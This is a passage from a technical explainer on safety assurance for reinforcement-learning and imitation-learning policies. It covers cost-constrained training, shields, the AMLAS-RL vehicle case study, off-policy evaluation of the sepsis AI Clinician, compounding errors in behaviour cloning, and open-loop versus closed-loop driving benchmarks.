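Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ the cap. A common training method rewards the policy with $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the price $\lambda$ as it goes:

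$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ is above the cap and falls while it is below, at a rate set by $\eta$. Engineers specify how many collisions they will tolerate, a number they can take from the hazard analysis, instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each collision.

A cap on an average does not limit the worst episodes. Suppose the cap is an average of 20 steps per mission in the zones. One policy spends 19 steps there on every mission. Another spends none on nine missions out of ten and 190 on the tenth, which probably ruins a tenth of its deliveries. Both policies average 19 steps and meet the cap, so training will select the second if it is faster.

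One remedy is to score each mission 1 if it exceeds 20 steps and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the probability of exceeding the limit, which engineers can cap at, for example, one mission in 1,000. This makes learning harder, because the score gives no signal until the twenty-first step. Another remedy is to cap the average number of steps in the worst 5 per cent of missions (the conditional value at risk), which is 19 for the first policy and 190 for the second.

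Neither remedy makes training good evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that breaks a limit once in 1,000 missions has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 training episodes without breaking it. Engineers still need to run enough separate trials of the finished policy to detect the violation rate they care about.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that could lead to disaster. To build one, engineers start with $S_0$, the set of all states in which no accident has happened, and repeatedly remove those from which an accident might be unavoidable:

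$$S_{k+1} = \{x \in S_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } S_k\}$$

When the set stops shrinking, every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The shield allows only such actions.

A car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by 20 km/h each second needs 25 metres to stop. If the shield checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.7 metres between checks. The shield must brake for an occupied crossing once fewer than about 27 metres remain, and until then it can allow any action the policy chooses. The main attraction of shields is that the safety argument rests on this short calculation instead of on a network with millions of parameters.

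The idea of letting a simple, trusted controller take over from a complex one is older than its use with learned policies. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes work on the Simplex architecture, which is built this way. In one version, the system calculates within tens of milliseconds which states it could reach next, so it can safely leave the complex controller in charge for longer.

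The calculation is reliable only if its model of the environment is accurate. If worn brakes or a wet road reduce the deceleration by a fifth, a car that starts braking at 25 metres reaches the crossing at 27 km/h. A shield also can't brake for a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Engineers also have to decide what pedestrians might do. If the model lets anyone on the pavement jump into the road at any moment, the car will hardly move in a city, but the shield offers no protection from such jumps if the model rules them out. SARL, a framework that Imrie and colleagues cite, takes its constraints from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving.

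Some shields are learned. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a human supervisor blocked dangerous actions during training until there were enough examples to train a supervised model to take over the blocking. This prevented harmful actions while the policy explored, but the trained model is a classifier, so engineers need to measure its misses as they would any other classifier's.

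Engineers should test the policy and the shield together, because an override can put the policy in a situation it never encountered in training. A policy that trains behind a shield may also learn to rely on it, because its unsafe choices have no consequences. Recording how often the shield intervenes is also useful, because the more often it intervenes, the more often safety depends on the shield's model being right.

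### A delivery vehicle from requirements to verification

AMLAS-RL adapts the University of York's AMLAS method to reinforcement learning and keeps its six stages. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate it on a vehicle that exists only in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

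**Stage 1, scoping.** The team derives three safety requirements from knowledge of the task and a HAZOP, a structured search for ways in which a system could deviate from its intended behaviour:

- The vehicle must reach the goal with energy to spare in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It must hit the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. (A collision endangers the people who have to retrieve the damaged vehicle.)

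Stage 2 sets the requirements for the learned component. The policy controls the whole vehicle here, so the vehicle's requirements apply to it unchanged. If it controlled only the steering, engineers would have to work out what the steering alone must achieve.

Stage 3, the data stage, produces data sets for a supervised model. A policy generates its own data by acting, so the developers instead write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. The data requirements apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics, give realistic sensor readings and cover the operating environment. Training must also revisit situations where appropriate.

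In stage 4, the learning stage, the network receives 48 distance readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speeds of two wheels. The reward increases with progress towards the goal, with an intended penalty of 0.1 for each step in a zone and 10 for a collision. The developers planned 500 training episodes of up to 500 steps each, longer than the energy would last, to encourage exploration. They then ran 1,000 internal trials.

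In stage 5, verification, the team ran 500 general trials with random positions and 250 targeted trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a mathematical model for model checking, which calculates the probability that such a model satisfies a formal requirement.

| Result | Internal trials (1,000) | General trials (500) | Targeted trials (250) | Model checking (from 5,000 trials) |
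|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally met its requirements but violated the first two when it started near the obstacle. They advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The vehicle therefore never reached stage 6, deployment, where the team would test complete deliveries and log the sequences of states that led to failures. For that stage, they suggest adding a shield and checking for odd behaviour, such as always driving in reverse, which could damage the goods.

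Several features of the design likely contributed to the failure. With random positions, the vehicle would seldom have started training right beside the obstacle, so it had little practice there. The penalties also make 100 steps in a zone as bad as one collision. Ten extra steps in a zone lose 1 point, so they improve the expected score whenever they lower the chance of a collision by more than 10 percentage points. Neither the reward nor the network's input reflects the limit of 20 steps. The twenty-first step carries the same penalty as the first, and the network receives only current distances, so it cannot account for steps already spent in the zones.

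### How much the vehicle's trials prove

The vehicle reached the goal in 304 of 500 general trials, which is too few to establish that it succeeds in 60 per cent of missions. The 95 per cent interval around the observed rate of 60.8 per cent runs from about 56 to 65 per cent. To put the whole interval above 60 per cent, the vehicle would have needed 322 successes in 500 trials, or the same success rate over about 14,300 trials. The developers chose a policy that just passed its internal test, which left the verification team almost no margin.

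The same caution applies to the failure. The interval for the targeted trials runs from 51 to 64 per cent, so these trials alone can't show that the vehicle misses the target near the obstacle. The difference of 3.2 points between the two sets of trials could easily be due to chance. The general trials give firmer evidence on collisions, with an upper limit of about 7 per cent, below the permitted 10, compared with about 11 per cent in the targeted trials.

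The average time in unsafe zones is the wrong measure for a requirement that limits each mission to 20 steps there. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, as in the general trials, yet a quarter of the missions would break the limit. An average of 15.51 guarantees only that no more than 74 per cent of missions went over 20 steps. An average above 20, as in the targeted trials, proves that at least one mission failed the requirement. The team should have reported how many missions exceeded 20 steps. With no violations in 500 missions, it could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of missions break the limit.

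Model checking adds less evidence than a reader might assume from its separate column. The model's states combine the vehicle's status, its energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones, and the team used the 5,000 trials to estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next. If they did this by counting moves in complete trials, the model visits each state as often, on average, as the trials did, so its probability of reaching the goal equals the share of trials that reached it. The 60.4 per cent would then be the result of a larger simulation, with an interval of 59.0 to 61.8 per cent that still includes values below 60.

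The method is more useful for finding the starting positions where failure is most likely, but how well it finds them depends on what the states include. The states here leave out the distance to the goal, so the model can't distinguish a vehicle that has nearly arrived from one that still has far to go.

The paper's formulas also contain two errors that show how a specification can go wrong. The reward is a progress term minus a penalty, but the penalty is printed as −0.1 for a step in a zone and −10 for a collision. As printed, the reward therefore gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formal requirements swap two states. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the requirements set a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3.

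The low collision rate suggests that the team's code did not contain the sign error. But an engineer who followed the printed formulas could train a vehicle to drive into obstacles, and the model checker would pass the vehicle if it crashed often enough. Engineers can guard against this with a simple test, deliberately steering the vehicle into the obstacle and confirming that its return falls and the formal check fails.

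### Retraining and leaving the simulator

All these results concern one trained policy. A second training run may produce a different one, just as copies of an image network differ in how they handle damaged images. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this for sepsis treatment. They sorted measurements from 19,275 intensive-care patients into 100 groups and trained a policy to choose one of 25 combinations of drug doses for each group. They then repeated the sorting four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Treatments chosen at random would agree about 4 per cent of the time.

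Some of these disagreements may be between doses that work equally well. But a safety case for one policy can't cover the next one, even if the data and the algorithm are the same. A developer who retrains every month needs either fresh trials each time or evidence about the training procedure as a whole. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one training run in ten produces a bad policy, the developer would need 29 runs in a row without a bad policy.

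The other change comes when the policy leaves the simulator, where small errors add up. Suppose that, at every step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most $\epsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the probability of any outcome, such as a collision, can then be wrong by up to

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^T$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and a mission lasts 250 steps, the error can reach 22 percentage points. Keeping it below one point would require an $\epsilon$ of about 1 in 25,000. This is the worst case, and in practice many errors cancel out. But training makes them less likely to cancel, because it favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

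Engineers have to measure the gap between simulated and real performance by running the same policy from the same starting positions in both settings. If the policy succeeds in 60 per cent of simulated missions, they need about 750 real missions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point drop. Imrie and colleagues' first vehicle had no such gap because it only had to work in the simulator, but they plan to train a physical robot in simulation and then deploy it.

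### Judging a policy from past records

In medicine there is often no simulator worth trusting, and trying out an untested policy on patients would be unethical. Researchers instead estimate how a new policy would have done from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance weighting. Let $\pi_b$ be the doctors' policy, which produced the records, and $\pi_e$ the new policy. Patient $i$ gets the weight

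$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(u_t \mid x_t)}$$

and the estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns $G_i$:

$$\hat{V}(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, G_i$$

Importance sampling estimates how well a new treatment policy would work from the records of past patients. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice, to make up for how few of them there are. With enough data, the estimate is accurate. But the number of patients needed can be enormous, because the method multiplies together the weights for each patient's successive treatment decisions.

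Suppose that doctors make 13 decisions for each patient, and that each decision has a 50 per cent chance of matching the new policy's recommendation. A patient whose treatment matched the policy at every decision has a weight of $2^{13}$, or 8,192, and every other patient has a weight of zero. On average, only one patient in 8,192 matches at every decision. A set of 3,855 records therefore has a 62 per cent chance of containing no such patient, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If exactly one patient matches and survives, the estimated survival rate is 8,192 / 3,855, or 212.5 per cent.

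Gottesman and colleagues compared a learned policy with the treatment of 3,855 test patients, who averaged 13 decisions each. On average, only 25 of these patients had treatment that matched the policy throughout, and they averaged 3.7 decisions each. The estimates of the policy's value were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

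More recent data sets have the same problem. Researchers often measure it with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all patients have equal weights, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, reports an evaluation in which the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$ and the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. That is 0.21 per cent of the total, and the study cites a rule of thumb that it should be at least 10 per cent.

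Several methods reduce the variance but have drawbacks. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this lowers the variance but introduces some bias. In the example with one matching patient, it would give a survival rate of 100 per cent, which is at least possible but still rests on one person. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model that predicts patients' outcomes, but they also do poorly when the effective sample is small. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from a purely model-based estimate by 0.055, more than the permitted 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference was 0.007. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates could share the same bias.

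Confounding means that something influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see which patients are very ill, but the records don't show it. The doctors treat 900 of 1,000 very ill patients and 100 of 1,000 others. Treatment cuts mortality from 40 to 30 per cent among the very ill and from 10 to 8 per cent among the others. In the records, 27.8 per cent of treated patients and 13 per cent of untreated patients die. Importance weighting would therefore put mortality under a policy of never treating anyone at 13 per cent, when the true figure is 25 per cent. No statistical test can confirm that the records include everything the doctors saw.

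### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states, and let the policy choose among 25 combinations of doses at each step. It received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers built 500 versions, kept the one with the best guaranteed performance on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

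Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that an AI system's decision on sepsis treatment matched or beat the doctors' 98 per cent of the time. That figure was an estimate from past records, since the system had not treated anyone.

The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 looks too high. Gottesman and colleagues suggest checking such values by converting them into deaths. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4 per cent, which corresponds to about 67 points before discounting. The doctors' score of 56.9 implies that discounting reduces rewards by about 15 per cent over a typical stay. A policy under which nobody died would therefore score about 85, almost exactly the same as the AI Clinician. Better doses of two kinds of treatment are unlikely to save nearly everyone with sepsis. More likely, the estimate gave extra weight to patients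 who did unusually well or had unusually short stays.

The researchers had tried to prevent a few patients from dominating the estimate by evaluating a softened policy, which gives the recommended treatment 99 per cent of the time and one of the others 1 per cent of the time. The softened policy gives every patient some weight, but it helps little. If the 1 per cent is spread evenly over 24 other treatments, a single departure from the recommended treatment makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

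*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter and colleagues, 2019) examines the system's advice for individual patients and disputes the claims made for it. One of its points is that a policy of never giving either drug also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replies that the evaluation of that policy counts only patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest. It argues that the same effect can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

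This answers part of the objection by showing that the AI Clinician isn't a no-treatment policy. But the reply concedes that the method can give a policy that would kill people a better ranking than the doctors. The patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice may be unusual in some other way, and the difference in average doses doesn't rule that out.

Jeter and colleagues also asked whether the model of how patients' conditions change fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against an actual 22.5. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model built by counting what happened to patients will reproduce their average outcome under the treatment they received. It may still mispredict the effects of treatments they seldom received, which are the ones that matter for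 a new policy. Model checking added little to the vehicle's trials for the same reason. In the Gottesman team's experiments, a similar model valued the policy derived from it at about 70, although a policy with no deaths would have scored about 50 for stays of average length.

The reply is more convincing on other points. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their test left out the decision whether to start treatment. They also criticised the system on the basis of one patient's record, which proves little. Komorowski and colleagues had sensibly limited the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. They report that doctors chose the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where doctors chose it 5 per cent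 of the time or less. Even at 5 per cent, each match between a doctor's choice and the recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by about 20, so three in a row multiply it by about 8,000.

The original study also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown, for a similar policy, why this kind of evidence misleads. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. Policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced similar curves. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a big difference mostly meant that a patient had received a lot of medication, usually because they were very ill.

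The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. Komorowski and two of his co-authors helped write both the 2018 critique and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines advise using past records to refine existing practice instead of looking for new treatments, because a policy close to the doctors' own has a larger effective sample size. A later model follows this advice by recommending only when to add vasopressin for patients already on another drug. According to *Optimal vasopressin initiation in septic shock*, the model recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, and mortality was lower when treatment matched its recommendations, but confounding could still explain the difference.

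In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing, which means following new patients instead of analysing old records. Researchers have since taken some steps towards this. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study that ran the system in two British hospital groups in "shadow mode", without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to study how the advice changes what doctors prescribe.

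Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* was to test whether the system could run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The study was to have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Its registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists its status as unknown. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, still calls for prospective evaluation before such systems are deployed. A randomised trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent would need about 12,000 patients.

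## Why can a good imitator fail once it acts for itself?

Estimates from past records are most reliable for a policy that acts much as the doctors did, and behaviour cloning aims for that kind of policy. It can still be a less cautious choice than it looks, because a policy that nearly always does what good drivers did may crash more often than they do. Engineers measure how often the policy agrees with the drivers in situations the drivers got into, and the policy's own mistakes lead to different ones.

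*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a policy that learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program that played almost perfectly. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no demonstration showed what to do when right up against one. The policy often ended up in that position and stayed there. More demonstrations didn't help, because the program never got stuck.

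The policy that brakes slightly late at the crossing has the same problem. Each error takes it further from the situations in the recordings, which makes the next error more likely. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls these cascading errors. A pedestrian detector's errors on neighbouring video frames can also be correlated, but one error doesn't cause the next.

### How a small error grows

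Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. An episode has $T$ decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Here $J$ is the expected total cost, so lower is better. The argument has three steps:

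1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the demonstrator would be. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at that step on the demonstrator's states.
2. After the first mistake, the demonstrations guarantee nothing. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
3. Adding up over all steps gives at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t T$. Since the $\epsilon_t$ average $\epsilon$, this equals $T \cdot T\epsilon$.

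With $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy, the result is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second has $T = 600$ steps. With an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000, the bound allows $600^2 \times 0.0001 = 36$ extra bad steps, because at most 6 per cent of minutes contain a mistake and the bound includes all 600 steps of such a minute as bad. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the expected number would be $T\epsilon = 0.06$.

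These are upper limits, and some tasks stay far below them. A car that wobbles and then straightens up, for example, makes almost no extra mistakes. Other tasks come close to the limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, so a single mistake spoils the following predictions until another mistake cancels it. With the same $T$ and $\epsilon$, their formula for this example gives about 17 mistakes.

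A crash happens only once, so it can be counted once, at the end of the episode, instead of at every remaining step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) shows that the same argument then gives a bound of $T\epsilon$. The share of minutes in which the policy crashes would exceed the demonstrator's by at most 6 percentage points. That bound is still far too weak for a safety case, because it allows one extra crash every 17 minutes. Guaranteeing no more than one extra crash in a million hours this way would require the policy to disagree with the driver in at most one decision in 36 billion.

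### Learning from corrections

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects training data in the states that the policy itself gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy takes control. For each state it reaches, the expert gives the action that would have been right.
3. The developers add these states and corrections to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
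4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that performs best on validation.

To see why this helps, suppose that a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself. Start with an episode in which the expert makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the policy one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover changes one decision. If the policy gets it wrong and the expert then takes over, the total cost rises by at most some amount $u$. After $T$ handovers,

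$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake after one bad step, $u$ is 1 and the bound for the minute of driving is 0.06. If nobody can recover from a mistake, such as driving off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

The comparison between 36 and 0.06 also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. It uses the same $\epsilon$ for both methods, but a low error rate is harder to achieve over the varied states that a series of imperfect policies visits than over tidy demonstrations. DAgger's full guarantee also includes an extra term that shrinks with more rounds of training, and the guarantee applies to the best policy in the series, which may not be the last.

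Cloning can have a similar guarantee if the demonstrations cover the states the policy will visit. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrators did, the extra cost is at most $CuT\epsilon$. With $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, the bound for the minute is 0.6. But if the policy reaches a state that no demonstrator visited, no finite $C$ is large enough, and only the $T^2\epsilon$ bound applies.

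Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. According to Bagnell, a kart trained by ordinary cloning fell off three or four times a lap, however much training data it had. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so a conventional test would have missed the problem. DAgger added about 1,000 corrected images in each round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the only input that depended on earlier decisions was the previously predicted letter, and raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

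Corrections can't make up for information that the policy doesn't receive. Bagnell describes a flying robot trained with DAgger that got through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. The robot sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one, because it had no memory of trees outside its field of view.

### Discrete choices and continuous control

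The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate per decision as given. But a longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate may fall as episodes get longer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that makes use of this. It concerns cloning with the log loss,

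$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)$$

which is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did. The sum over an episode measures how likely the policy is to reproduce all of the demonstrator's choices in it. Foster and colleagues showed that with this loss, a longer horizon may have no adverse effect on performance.

In a simplified version, each demonstration is a single example, and it counts as wrong if the policy disagrees with a consistent demonstrator anywhere in it. If the policy agrees throughout 3,000 new demonstrations, the zero-failure rule lets engineers claim with 95 per cent confidence that it departs from the demonstrator in fewer than about one episode in 1,000, whether an episode lasts a minute or an hour.

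The older bound requires the policy to match the demonstrator exactly. This is feasible when the policy has only a few choices, such as whether to brake, but not when it sets a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth function learned from $n$ perfect examples. The average error can be as small as $1/n$, but the probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero, so the $\epsilon$ in the bound is 1 and the bound is useless.

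For continuous actions, they prove a much worse result. They construct a family of control problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and consistent, and disturbances die away by themselves. For any learning method that produces a smooth policy without randomness, or with the same randomness in every state, some problem in the family has an error in use of at least about

$$1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n$$

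times a constant, up to a ceiling. Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon_n$ is the size of the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's states with $n$ demonstrations. After 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving in the earlier example, the factor is about 130.

The reason is that demonstrations without errors don't show how the system responds to a correction. In a one-dimensional version of the argument, a small error $x$ changes according to

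$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

where $\xi$ is either +1 or −1 and the demonstrations don't reveal which. Let $\rho$ be 1.1. Close to zero, any smooth policy is approximately $u = kx$, so each step multiplies the error by either $k + 1.1$ or $k - 1.1$. Choosing $k = -1.1$ removes the error at once if $\xi$ is +1, but more than doubles it at every step if $\xi$ is −1. Whatever the value of $k$, at least one of the two factors has a size of 1.1 or more, and after 50 steps the error is then at least 117 times as large.

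This simplified system is unstable if left alone. The system in the main result would stay stable if the policy did nothing, but doing nothing would not reproduce the demonstrator's actions. When Simchowitz and colleagues ran experiments on such a system, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell as training went on, while its error in use rose, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

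The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy to make the same choices as the demonstrator with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues assume only that its actions are close to the demonstrator's, and a slightly different steering angle at every step can take a car far off course. Their result also describes the worst case, and they show that cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

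Engineers might try to get the better guarantee by rounding steering angles to a fixed list of values. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that, with the log loss, the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition. A safety case that relied on this result would need evidence for both conditions.

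Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunks of $k$ actions reduce the worst-case growth over $H$ steps from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 24 steps and chunks of eight, it falls from about 17 million to 729. Basing each action on an old observation gives the same benefit, but both methods are poorly suited to traffic because they delay the policy's response to anything new. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 13 metres during a chunk of eight actions, and it can't respond to a pedestrian who steps out before the chunk ends.

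It is less clear how much compounding error matters in ordinary robot tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it strongly affected the best chunk length (the number of actions a robot carries out before observing again) only in the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations. This fits the theory, since more demonstrations usually cover more states. But it mattered more whether the expert's actions depended only on the present state, so some of an imitator's failures may have causes other than accumulated error.

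The hardware that carries out the actions can also amplify errors. Many robots have a controller that pulls each joint towards the position the policy asks for. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) shows that in a standard model of such a controller, a stiffer pull increases the position error caused by the policy's mistakes, while more damping reduces it. Ranking controller settings by the policy's error on held-out data can therefore give the wrong order.

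### Low prediction error, bad driving

An open-loop test leaves out all these effects because the recorded driver determines every input. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained 45 steering models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each one at several points during training. They then compared each model's error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

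Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Three models from the study had errors of 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips. Two other models also had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first made brief but large mistakes in turns, which hardly affected its average error.

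The correlation depended heavily on the test data. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where the researchers had disturbed the steering and the driver had recovered. It rose to 0.77 when they included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble what a car's camera records after the car has gone off course. Changing the error measure also helped. The most successful alternative identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 for squared error.

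Measuring accuracy separately for turns also helps, because mistakes there are more dangerous. On real dashboard recordings, two models chose the right one of four actions 78.0 and 83.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 32.4 and 50.7 per cent of the time in turns. Neither model was allowed to drive, so the recordings don't show which would have been safer.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) reported a more striking mismatch in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, legal speed and a safe distance, and a collision that is the car's fault usually reduces it to zero.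 Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars react | Closed-loop score, other cars follow the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, without information about other road users | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without information about the car's own motion | 64 | 72 | 73 |
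| IDM | Simple car-following rule | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule that simulates 15 plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score in the comparison, even though its only inputs were the car's own motion and the route ahead, with no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. A car-following rule published in 2000 drove better than any of the learned planners. PDM-Hybrid doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score without changing how the car drove, because its learned part altered the plan only after the first two seconds, and the simulator didn't use that part of the plan to control the car.

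A low open-loop score doesn't prove that a planner drives badly either. In one scenario, the simple rule lost points for taking a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors added up and it left the road.

Closed-loop scores also have faults. Replaying the human's drive scored only 80 when the other cars reacted. Those cars kept strictly to the centre of their lanes and were unrealistically passive. Cars that followed the recording instead ignored the tested car. The planners also had perfect information about their surroundings. The results show that open-loop scores are a poor guide to closed-loop driving in this simulator, but they don't show that a rule that scored 92 would be safe on a road.

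Evaluators still need to check what a score measures when they use newer benchmarks. NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark cited in *ExecDiffuser* (2026), is a non-reactive simulation, so it can't test how a manoeuvre affects other drivers. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) examines rare situations, which Dauner and colleagues did not test separately.

### Braking because the brake light is on

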